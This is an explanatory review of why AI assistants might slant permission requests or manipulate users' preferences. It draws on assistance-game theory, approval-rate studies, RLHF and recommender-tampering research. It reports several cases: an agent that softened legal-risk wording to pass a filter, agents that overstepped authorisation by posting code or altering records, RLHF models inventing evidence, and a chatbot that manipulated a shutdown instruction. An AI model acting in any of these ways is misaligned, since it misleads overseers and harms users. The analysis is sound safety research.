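Suppose the assistant always asks but cannot say which code it has. The person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The average payoff over all four cases is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the best the pair can do without further communication. The assistant therefore skips asking permission half the time, even though it wants exactly what the person wants.

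The result changes if the assistant can tell the person the type of code. The person can then approve only the two good combinations, and always asking earns (3 + 5)/4 = 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to pass on everything it has observed can always ask without loss. They also prove that a party who knows everything the other knows can safely decide alone.

Giving the person slightly more information can make the assistant ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about both types of code when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the full number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the best plan has the assistant ask about only one type. Letting the assistant send a slightly richer message can also reduce how often it asks. A designer who measures safety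 by the number of requests could therefore mistake an improvement for a failure.

All these results assume that asking carries no penalty and that the person draws the right conclusion from being asked. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an example where both assumptions fail. A warehouse robot detects that a shelf bracket is about to give way, which the operator cannot see. Taking an item from the shelf is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator puts the risk at 30%, so they expect taking the item to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, and would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking lowers the payoff by 100. The robot shares the operator's goals, but it expects the question to change nothing, so it proceeds and causes the accident. If both had understood a question as a sign of danger,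 the robot would have asked and the operator would have stopped it.

When a household assistant requests approval for every purchase, a request does not signal that a particular purchase is a concern, so the assistant has to state any warning in the text of the request. If an earlier system has trained the approver to agree to everything, even an assistant with the right objective has less reason to ask.

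An assistant that asks for approval may also withhold information for the person's benefit. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) identifies three reasons. The assistant may hide options it knows won't work because it has no other way to point the person to the good ones. It may disguise a choice to find out what the person prefers. Or it may simplify a decision for someone who makes mistakes. The first reason disappears if the assistant can simply tell the person what it knows. The second disappears if the assistant can do this and the person can state the preference.

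The third reason is harder to remove because it doesn't depend on either side having private information. In the paper's example, a person must choose between two settings for a command. One is worthless and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies the better setting and gives its average value, 4. The person makes more mistakes when the difference between the settings looks small. Under the paper's error model, the person earns an average of about 3.93 after reading the summary and 3.86 after reading the manual, so the assistant should show the summary. The advantage is tiny, and few people would object to a good summary. But the same reasoning could justify leaving out a drawback that the assistant thinks the approver would overrate, and the approver couldn't easily tell this from a sales tactic.

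### Three objectives behind the same gate

Developers can give a permission-seeking agent different objectives: task reward, the person's own utility, or approval itself. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger of rewarding approval with the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is and maximises the answers. Over time, it may learn to make the user easier to satisfy, or simply more likely to give high ratings.

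If the assistant earns 1 for each yes and 0 for each no, its objective doesn't depend on what happens after approval. The gain from slanting a request is the change in the probability of a yes, minus any reward the assistant loses by slanting it. The assistant also gains by sending many requests that nobody would refuse, whether or not they are useful. But it has no reason to bypass the approval step, because a purchase made without asking earns nothing.

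| What the agent's reward counts | A bad purchase with a grant | Reason to slant a request | Reason to avoid asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed purchases | Counts as a success | Whenever it makes a yes more likely at low enough cost | Whenever the approver might refuse |
| Approvals | Counts as a success | Whenever it makes a yes more likely at low enough cost | None |
| The person's own utility | Counts as a loss | Mainly when the approver often errs | When the approver often errs or knows less, or when asking is costly |

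Uesato and colleagues consider two features that make approval a safer reward. First, the person rates how desirable a proposed action is overall, including its long-term consequences, so the agent can be myopic, choosing the action with the highest expected rating now and ignoring future ratings. A myopic agent gains nothing by making the approver more compliant later. Second, the person can rate the action before the agent takes it, which prevents the action from corrupting its own rating. Neither feature removes the agent's incentive to slant its description of the action, which still comes before the rating. Uesato and colleagues' theory also assumes that the person knows enough to rate actions accurately.

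The person's own utility gives the best incentives in the table, but the agent's objective may not have to match it exactly. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. Overman and Bayati assume that each party's total value is the sum of a shared quantity and a private term that the party's own behaviour cannot affect. If the agent gains by asking less, the gain must then come from the shared quantity, which also counts towards the human's value. The human's private term could still fall when the agent asks less, so they add an assumption about the burden of asking. Under these conditions, an agent that benefits from more autonomy cannot make the human worse off. A reward for completed purchases doesn't meet the conditions, because buying a dishwasher that doesn't fit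 raises the assistant's score and leaves the household with a machine it can't use.

Overman and Bayati also trained two language models, one as the agent and one as the human, on tasks such as granting access to a smart lock, and found fewer safety violations. In their game, though, the agent decides only whether to ask, not how to word the request. The result is therefore evidence that training can teach an agent when to ask, but not that it will ask honestly.

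Even an agent with exactly the same utility as a person can leave that person without control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user's instruction about whether to shut down. It then works out what the user really values and does the opposite of that instruction. The user gets the right outcome. But if the user's values changed so that being obeyed was what mattered, the chatbot would behave the same way and leave the user worse off than if it had shut down.

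Developers cannot write a person's utility into training code. If they could, Carey and Everitt note, they could build an agent to maximise it directly and would have much less need for instructions. They have to use a substitute instead, and the agent's incentive to ask honestly depends on how well that substitute tracks the person's utility. If the developers count every dishwasher the household keeps as a success, for example, the assistant gains when the approver agrees to the purchase and then finds it too much trouble to send the machine back.

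## What happens when people approve agents' requests

An agent benefits from slanting a request only if doing so can turn a refusal into an approval, so the incentive depends partly on how often approvers refuse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, each of which asks them to allow a single step such as running a command. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%.

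The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It suspects that users approve commands reflexively, partly because they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. But a user can reject a safe plan because they would rather do the work another way, while few people care which of two harmless commands an agent runs.

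### Whether people notice a bad request

Researchers measuring attention need a request that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt did not run the command.

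Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a separate model checks actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that testers had approved. It missed 6 that testers had blocked, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and published these figures to support the change. It therefore had an interest in showing that human review performs badly. The testers were also working on a project that wasn't theirs, and people protecting their own files may read more closely. But even if they were three times as attentive, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands. The decline during a session is less certain than the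 overall rate, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

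Many people admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

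Harmful commands are easier for an approver to spot than actions that look useful but go beyond the task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, including dealing with an inbox and a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond the day's goals, such as reading the user's bank activity to help with the trip budget. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?*, the experiment had 113 participants, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped. Letting participants write rules in advance blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when the agent made a request.

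### Why a high approval rate is not evidence of manipulation

A high approval rate shows that the approver is inattentive rather than that the agent is manipulative. In both experiments, the researchers chose the bad requests, so no agent had worked out how to get them approved.

An agent gains less by slanting a single request when the approver is inattentive. In the earlier dishwasher example, approval was worth 8 more to the assistant than refusal. If the approver says yes 97% of the time, slanting a request adds at most 0.03 × 8 = 0.24 on average. For plans that the approver rejects 39% of the time, it could add up to 0.39 × 8 = 3.12. An agent would gain more by slanting only the few requests that the approver is likely to refuse. But the greater danger with inattentive approvers is that bad requests get through without any manipulation, since the testers would usually have approved a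 dangerous command if an agent had simply asked.

Claude Code users also grant standing permissions freely. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Users were trying to get rid of interruptions, and the product gave them a way to do so. These figures aren't evidence that Claude sought the permissions.

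People who approved agents' requests may have had few better options. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems for user-level permissions, compared them with five commercial agents, and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

### How mistakes affect trust

People may be less willing to approve an agent's later requests if they catch it asking for data it doesn't need. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data with the assistant's tools. For each piece of data, they could choose to share it always, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant asked for data it didn't need.

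The mistakes made participants less willing to give standing grants. The proportion who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% when the assistant asked only for necessary data to 25.6% when it also asked for unnecessary data. The proportion who never chose "never share" fell from 32% to 21.2%. Part of the first change may have occurred because there were only five questions with mistakes, compared with fifteen without, so people had fewer chances to choose "always share". Having fewer chances would also have raised the second figure, so its fall is better evidence that people became more cautious.

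This caution depended on participants noticing the mistake. They refused to share unnecessary data 62.5% of the time when they recognized that it was unnecessary, but shared it 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary. Only 3% of participants never shared anything unnecessary, even though Wu and colleagues had asked them about privacy beforehand and attached a warning to every permission question.

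An agent that plans ahead therefore has a reason to avoid mistakes and a reason to hide the ones it makes. The study doesn't show that any agent does either. The researchers inserted the mistakes themselves, and participants were making decisions about an imaginary assistant. Participants also chose "always share" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment and 22.2% of those about finance, so an approver's willingness to grant requests in one area is a poor guide to their willingness in another.

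### An agent that softened its report

Evidence about approvers needs to be paired with evidence about how agents behave when a person or an AI system judges their work. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 scenarios in which an agent's performance target conflicts with rules it has to follow. In one, the agent must invite 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify, and it has the access needed to alter the other patients' records. A panel of AI judges decided whether each agent had intentionally broken its constraints. Across 12 models, violation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine models had rates of at least 25%.

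One case resembles a slanted request. The model GLM-5.1 played LegalShield, an agent that flags legal risks in data-processing contracts. It found that a validation script would reject its report if it contained terms such as "high risk", "GDPR" or "penalties", so it listed substitutes, including "elevated concern" and "sanctions", and used them throughout. Li and colleagues point out that the report lacked the terms a human reviewer would search for.

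The agent was trying to get past a keyword filter, though, and no person read the report. The case shows that a model will soften a warning to pass a check, but not that it was trying to mislead a reviewer or that a reviewer would have missed the risks.

Each scenario had one version that told the agent to make sure it met the target and another that only described the target and what depended on it. More explicit pressure doesn't always make an agent behave worse. Out of 473 pairs of runs, 50 contained a violation only under the direct order and 30 only under the softer wording. LegalShield was one of the 30. GLM-5.1 reported the risks accurately when ordered to pass, but committed a violation under the softer wording.

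The setting also mattered. Agents checking statistics for a journal submission broke the rules in 66.7% of runs, compared with 4.5% for agents doing nearly the same work for a grant renewal. Such large differences between similar tasks make it risky to predict how an agent will treat a human approver from how it treats a script.

### Training on human approval

Many language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

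"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (Wen et al., 2024) trained small models of the time on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly. After training, evaluators approved the models' outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness barely improved. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

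The paper became a standard example of approval rewarding deception, but later work has considerably weakened its evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious faults in the question-answering experiment. The training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the text.

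Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the three set-ups with a newer model, added the missing text and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer scored higher while getting less accurate. When they removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern didn't return. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the old model or other details as well as on the missing text.

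Wen, the first author of the original study, told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model's information was deliberately limited, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentions the choice. Their own rerun didn't use human evaluators or repeat the programming task, where they found less severe cuts to the text. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt the size of the effect that Wen and colleagues measured.

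The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading models. But its faults suggest that the risk may be greatest when a model can't find the right answer and the person judging it can't check the answer. Such a model has little to gain except by sounding right. A household assistant could be in that position if it knew little about dishwashers and the person approving its requests never looked at the specifications.

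Two later theoretical papers discuss the subject, but neither tests whether an agent slants its requests for permission, so that evidence is still missing. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses the original result as an example of how a flawed reward can make a model's behaviour change abruptly to a persuasive style, and accepts the measurements without questioning them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which patterns in people's ratings lead to a model that agrees with its users too readily.

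### Agents that act without asking

An agent can also avoid the risk of refusal by not asking. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents go beyond what a user has authorised. The researchers, mostly at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent posts the user's sensitive code there, then reports the correct fix.

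The study tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks, over 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate for each combination ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as vague instructions or an inconvenient approved procedure (23.5%), than when malicious instructions were planted in their materials (17.6%).

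The 19.2% doesn't measure how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the tasks came from known failures and the test environment deliberately left the unauthorised actions possible. It also doesn't measure how often agents manipulate, because an agent that posts code to a forum may have misread its instructions, and the result doesn't show that it expected a refusal. Anthropic describes similar incidents with its own agents as overeagerness. In one, an agent asked to clean up old branches of a code repository also tried to delete remote ones.

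The agents contacted a simulated user before finishing the task in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area. But the simulated user had fixed preferences, was instructed to refuse every unauthorised proposal, and could not get tired or be persuaded. Zhang and colleagues say that studies with real people are needed before anyone concludes that asking caused the lower rate. An approver as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would probably have approved many of the same proposals, giving the agents permission to overstep.

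### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No experiment published in 2026 appears to vary how much an agent gains from approval and then measure the requests it writes. The closest is in *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), which studies agents that operate a phone's apps. The researchers kept a permission pop-up the same and changed the agent's task, which substantially changed whether the agent allowed the request. An agent's task can therefore distort its judgement about permissions. However, the agents in this experiment decided on permissions themselves, so they had nobody to persuade.

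An older comparison comes closer to changing how much approval is rewarded. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their outputs were correct, and when these models were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often. The incentive account predicts this, since approval no longer earned the models anything by itself. But the models were answering questions and writing programs, not asking for permission, and some of the comparison comes from the code that Chandna and colleagues criticised.

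To test this directly, researchers could give an agent the same purchase and facts in two conditions, rewarding it for completed purchases in one and for correct decisions in the other. They would then count how often its requests in each condition left out a drawback such as the 45-centimetre gap.

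## What a preference-inferring agent gains by changing the user

The inferring version of the household assistant buys without asking, so it has no approver to win over. Its score depends on how well its purchases match what the household likes, or seems to like. It can raise that score by choosing better purchases, changing the household's tastes, or distorting the evidence of those tastes.

### The preference diagram

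In the causal influence diagram for this design, the decision node is an action, such as suggesting a brand of coffee. Repeated suggestions affect the user's preferences, and preferences affect behaviour: what the user buys, returns and rates. The assistant computes its estimate from this behaviour, and its utility depends on how well its purchases fit the estimate:

action → user's preferences → behaviour → estimate → utility

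A shorter path skips the preferences:

action → behaviour → estimate → utility

The user's preferences, the user's behaviour and the agent's estimate of those preferences all lie on paths from the agent's decision to its utility, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on each. If the developers reward ratings or clicks directly, behaviour affects utility without going through the estimate, so the paths through preferences and behaviour remain even if the estimate is removed.

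An assistant that uses the shorter path engages in feedback tampering. For instance, it could ask for a rating on the day the dishwasher arrives, when everyone is glad to stop washing up and nobody has yet tried to sleep through the noise. The household likes quiet as much as before, but the recorded rating suggests that it doesn't mind noise. An assistant that uses the longer path engages in user tampering. It could suggest capsule coffee every week until the household prefers capsules, which are easy to predict and reorder. The household's ratings would then accurately reflect its new preference.

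Better inference helps only against feedback tampering. A developer can teach the assistant to discount first-day ratings, and the household will eventually complain about the noisy dishwasher anyway. But if the assistant has changed the household's taste in coffee, its estimate of that taste is accurate, and each new purchase confirms it.

### Choosing what to learn

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. Its running example is a child choosing between banking and medicine, who asks one parent for advice and adopts the answer. The child would get a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function and 1 under the doctor's, because banking is the easier career to do well in. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose its reward function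 by choosing whom to ask, so a child that maximises reward will ask the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with. In an unriggable process, the average

E[learned reward function | policy]

is the same for every policy. An agent with a riggable process may accept a certain loss to get the reward function it wants. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1, whichever career the child takes up. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking her is worse by both standards: the banker's reward function gives 9 where it would have given 10, and the doctor's gives 0 where it would have given 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent maximising reward under an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

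An agent can still exploit an unriggable learning process. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap which reward function goes with which colour. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded when its own side loses, and losing is much easier than winning.

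The stricter condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not alter. If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals such a fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But the process is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of which parent to ask decides the career.

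The household assistant faces a similar choice if one partner cares about price and the other about noise. If it scores itself by the first answer it gets, it does best by asking whichever partner is easier to please.

An agent can also gain by not learning what the user prefers. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. The banker's reward function gives 10 for the money, the doctor's gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each step. Until the agent asks a parent, it weights the two reward functions equally. In one version, both parents would say "doctor". The agent learned to go straight for the money, which it valued at 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step). By the doctor's reward function, it scored −0.1, when it could have scored 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope. Asking would have led it to adopt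 a reward function that offered less, so it didn't ask. An assistant that scores itself by its own estimate of the household's preferences could likewise have reason never to ask about the noise.

Armstrong and colleagues use an envelope to illustrate how to avoid these problems. An agent told to maximise the reward function written in an envelope an hour ago can learn that function but can't change it. If the agent is told instead to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the contents itself. Household assistants resemble the second case because they keep learning from people whom their actions affect. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Developers usually want users to be able to correct an assistant, so they can't simply fix its reward function in advance.

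### The hidden preference variable

A system can gain by changing its users even if it doesn't explicitly estimate their preferences. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) examines recommenders that treat a user's recent clicks as the state, the next item as the action and engagement as the reward. A diagram with only these variables has no node for the user's mind, so every path in it appears to show the recommender serving the user well.

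In a thought experiment by Kasirzadeh and Evans, two students have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One clicked out of interest in politics, and the other because friends appeared in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Clicks therefore depend on something outside the record, which Kasirzadeh and Evans represent as a hidden variable for the user's preferences, opinions and interests.

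Recommendations can change this variable, so the corrected diagram contains a new path:

recommendation → preferences at the next step → recorded clicks at the step after → reward

It resembles the path through influenced opinions in Everitt and colleagues' recommender, except that the change and the resulting clicks occur at different steps.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then separate the opportunity from its use with two definitions:

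- User tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the hidden variable at some step. The system must be able to change the variable, and some change must raise its expected reward.
- A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, its policy picks a different action from the one it would have learned in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. The training process must be the same in both worlds.

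Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender that exploited user tampering in simulation. The second definition is easy to apply in a simulator, where a programmer can switch off the effect of recommendations on users, train again, and compare the results. A company with real users can't switch off that effect, so it would have to approximate the comparison.

### Why the user is part of the environment

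Kasirzadeh and Evans classify user tampering as transition tampering, meaning that the system changes how its environment will respond to later actions. The user is part of that environment and determines which clicks follow which recommendation. Although the user's response decides whether a recommendation earns a reward, they don't classify user tampering as reward tampering, because the recommender never alters its reward function, an explicit rule that turns recorded clicks into numbers.

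In reward-function tampering, by contrast, the reward function has an intended setting that the agent's actions cannot change. The agent is rewarded according to its model of that setting and can influence how the model develops, so it gains by making the model more generous than the intended setting. In recommendation, the user's preferences correspond to the intended setting, but the agent's actions do change them. Once they have changed, there may be no intended setting left to compare with the model.

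The classification affects which remedies can work. Several remedies for reward-function tampering assume that the hidden setting has no effect on what the agent observes next. A recommender can't meet this condition, because it learns from clicks, which are informative only because they reflect the user's preferences.

### When the reward function itself changes

Treating the user as part of the environment explains how the recommender gains, but it leaves out how the user would have judged the change beforehand. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models this by giving each state of mind, θ, its own reward function, R_θ. A person's θ covers everything that affects how they evaluate an action, including their beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change both θ and the outside world, so a person can now give a high reward to an action that they would have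 given a low reward last year.

Someone has to decide which θ counts. A recommender that maximises total clicks in effect uses the person's state of mind at each moment:

R_θ₀(first action) + R_θ₁(second action) + R_θ₂(third action) + …

The paper calls this objective real-time reward, and it is only one of the paper's eight definitions of alignment. It seems natural because the person living through each moment is the one who judges it.

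In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and leaving him alone returns him to his old self. The rewards for each step are:

| Bob's state of mind at that step | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| His original one | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

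If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every one of H steps, it gets −100 from the original Bob and then 100 from the converted Bob at each later step, for a total of 100H − 200. Leaving him alone earns 10H. Inaction therefore earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but influence earns more over three (100 against 30) and over any longer horizon. The threshold would be the same if leaving Bob alone were worth 0, because the two policies would tie at two steps and influence would still earn more at three.

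The original Bob's reward function assigns −300 to three steps of conspiracy theories. The converted Bob's reward function assigns 300 to the same three steps and −300 to three steps of being left alone. No policy is best under both reward functions, and the real-time objective uses the reward function of whichever Bob the system creates.

The arithmetic works for any lasting change in a user. Let b be the reward per step from the user as they are, a the reward per step after the change, n the number of steps that remain afterwards, and c what the system gives up while bringing the change about. The gain from changing the user is

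n(a − b) − c.

For Bob, a − b is 90, so the system gains 90 at each remaining step. It loses 110 on the first step, because it gets −100 instead of 10. The net gain is 90 − 110 = −20 with one step remaining and 180 − 110 = 70 with two. A permission-seeking agent gains once from each slanted request, whereas a preference-inferring agent can gain from a changed preference at every later step.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that if these numbers are right, the system should convert Bob because he will be happier. This assumes that a person's welfare is the sum of their welfare at separate moments, and that the scores of two very different Bobs are on the same scale. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, and a rating collected from a user at one moment doesn't show how to compare it with the ratings of a later self.

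In another of the paper's examples, maximizing real-time reward leads the agent to influence a person who prefers inaction both before and after being influenced. The person originally gives inaction 5 and influence 0, and after being influenced gives inaction 25 and influence 20. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points, but the influenced person scores each action 20 points higher. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, while influence at every step except the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. An assistant could similarly increase its reward by getting a household to give higher star ratings, even if the household's ranking of the products stayed the same.

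The rewards and transitions don't determine whether an influence is objectionable either. The paper gives Bob's exact rewards to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges when she is tired but wants them when she is energised. Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would want the trainer to nudge Diana, though others would call that paternalistic. A rule based only on the rewards and transitions must treat the two cases alike.

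### Long and short horizons

Bob's case suggests that influence becomes more attractive as the horizon grows, and *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proves this for a finite setting without randomness. In this setting, a person starts with one reward function, and a particular action permanently changes it to another. Each moment is judged by the person's preferences at that moment. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without it, then every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough.

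The proof works because the system can change the user in a finite number of steps and so loses only a finite amount along the way. After the change, even a tiny advantage per step eventually adds up to more than that loss. If a recommender loses 1,000 clicks while changing a user and then gains one extra click a day, it recovers the loss after 1,000 days.

Real users may drift back, as Bob does whenever the system leaves him alone, so the theorem doesn't cover even Bob. They may also leave the service before the system recovers the reward it gave up to change them. And many systems discount future rewards, which limits the total gain from the change and can keep it below that loss however long the user stays. The theorem is therefore a reason to worry about long horizons, but it doesn't establish how long is too long for a particular product.

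Shortening the horizon removes any influence that takes more steps than the system can plan for, and it makes influence less worthwhile when the benefits come slowly. But it can keep the system from accounting for the later drawbacks of influence. The paper's example is clickbait, which attracts clicks at first and then leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations.

Suppose a trusting user clicks on 12 of every 100 clickbait items and 10 of every 100 ordinary ones. After a round of clickbait, the user clicks on only 5 of the next 100 items, whatever they are. A recommender that maximizes clicks over one round shows clickbait, because 12 is more than 10. One that maximizes clicks over two rounds starts with ordinary items, because saving clickbait until last gets 10 + 12 = 22 clicks, while starting with it gets 12 + 5 = 17. If it makes a new two-round plan after each round, it never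 shows clickbait, because each plan saves it for the second round. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The one-round recommender has no instrumental control incentive on the user's trust, because the user's disillusionment is only a side effect. Under the paper's own, broader definition, an incentive for influence exists whenever every optimal policy makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

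Kasirzadeh and Evans's second definition also gives an odd result in the clickbait case. The two-round recommender withholds clickbait because clickbait would damage trust. In a world where recommendations couldn't affect users, the same training would teach it to show clickbait every time. Because its policy differs between the two worlds, the definition counts it as exploiting user tampering, even though it only avoids annoying people. The definition tests whether a policy depends on its effect on the user, but not whether that effect is welcome.

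Some influence earns more reward than inaction only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructed cases, inaction earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who shortened the horizon from 30 steps to 10 as a precaution would create an incentive to influence the user.

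The horizon isn't always obvious from the code. A recommender might pick each video by predicting how long the user's whole viewing session will last. It plans only one choice ahead, but its prediction covers everything the user watches afterwards. If the developers keep retraining the predictor on the sessions that the latest version produces, and its predictions are accurate enough, the recommender ends up choosing the same videos as a system that plans the whole session. An analyst drawing the diagram should therefore set the horizon to the longest period covered by any metric the system optimises.

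### The case for a fixed true preference

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed, gives preference inference a strong defence against all this. The robot's reward in that game depends on what the human really wants, represented by the fixed parameter θ, and the robot uses its estimate of θ only to choose actions that earn that reward. Ward (2021), in *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, draws this kind of reward learning as an influence diagram in which no arrow leads from the robot's decision to θ, so the robot cannot have an instrumental control incentive on θ.

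The robot can still affect the human's behaviour, which in turn affects the robot's later choices. But the robot gains only if the behaviour becomes more informative. Suppose a household is equally likely to care about price or about noise, but not both. A cheap dishwasher is worth 10 to a household that cares about price, and a quiet one is worth 6 to a household that cares about noise. The wrong machine is worth 0.

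With accurate evidence, the assistant always buys the right machine and earns (10 + 6)/2 = 8 on average. If it makes every household appear to care about price, it always buys the cheap machine and earns only (10 + 0)/2 = 5, because the corrupted evidence misleads only the assistant. If its developers had instead scored it by its own estimate, it would score 10, because every household would seem very happy with the cheap machine.

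Now suppose the assistant can turn a household that cares about noise into one that cares about price, before learning which kind it is dealing with. The average scores are then:

| Preferences used for scoring | Leave everything alone | Corrupt the evidence | Change the household |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own estimate | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| The household's preferences at the time | 8 | 5 | 10 |
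| The household's original preferences | 8 | 5 | 5 |

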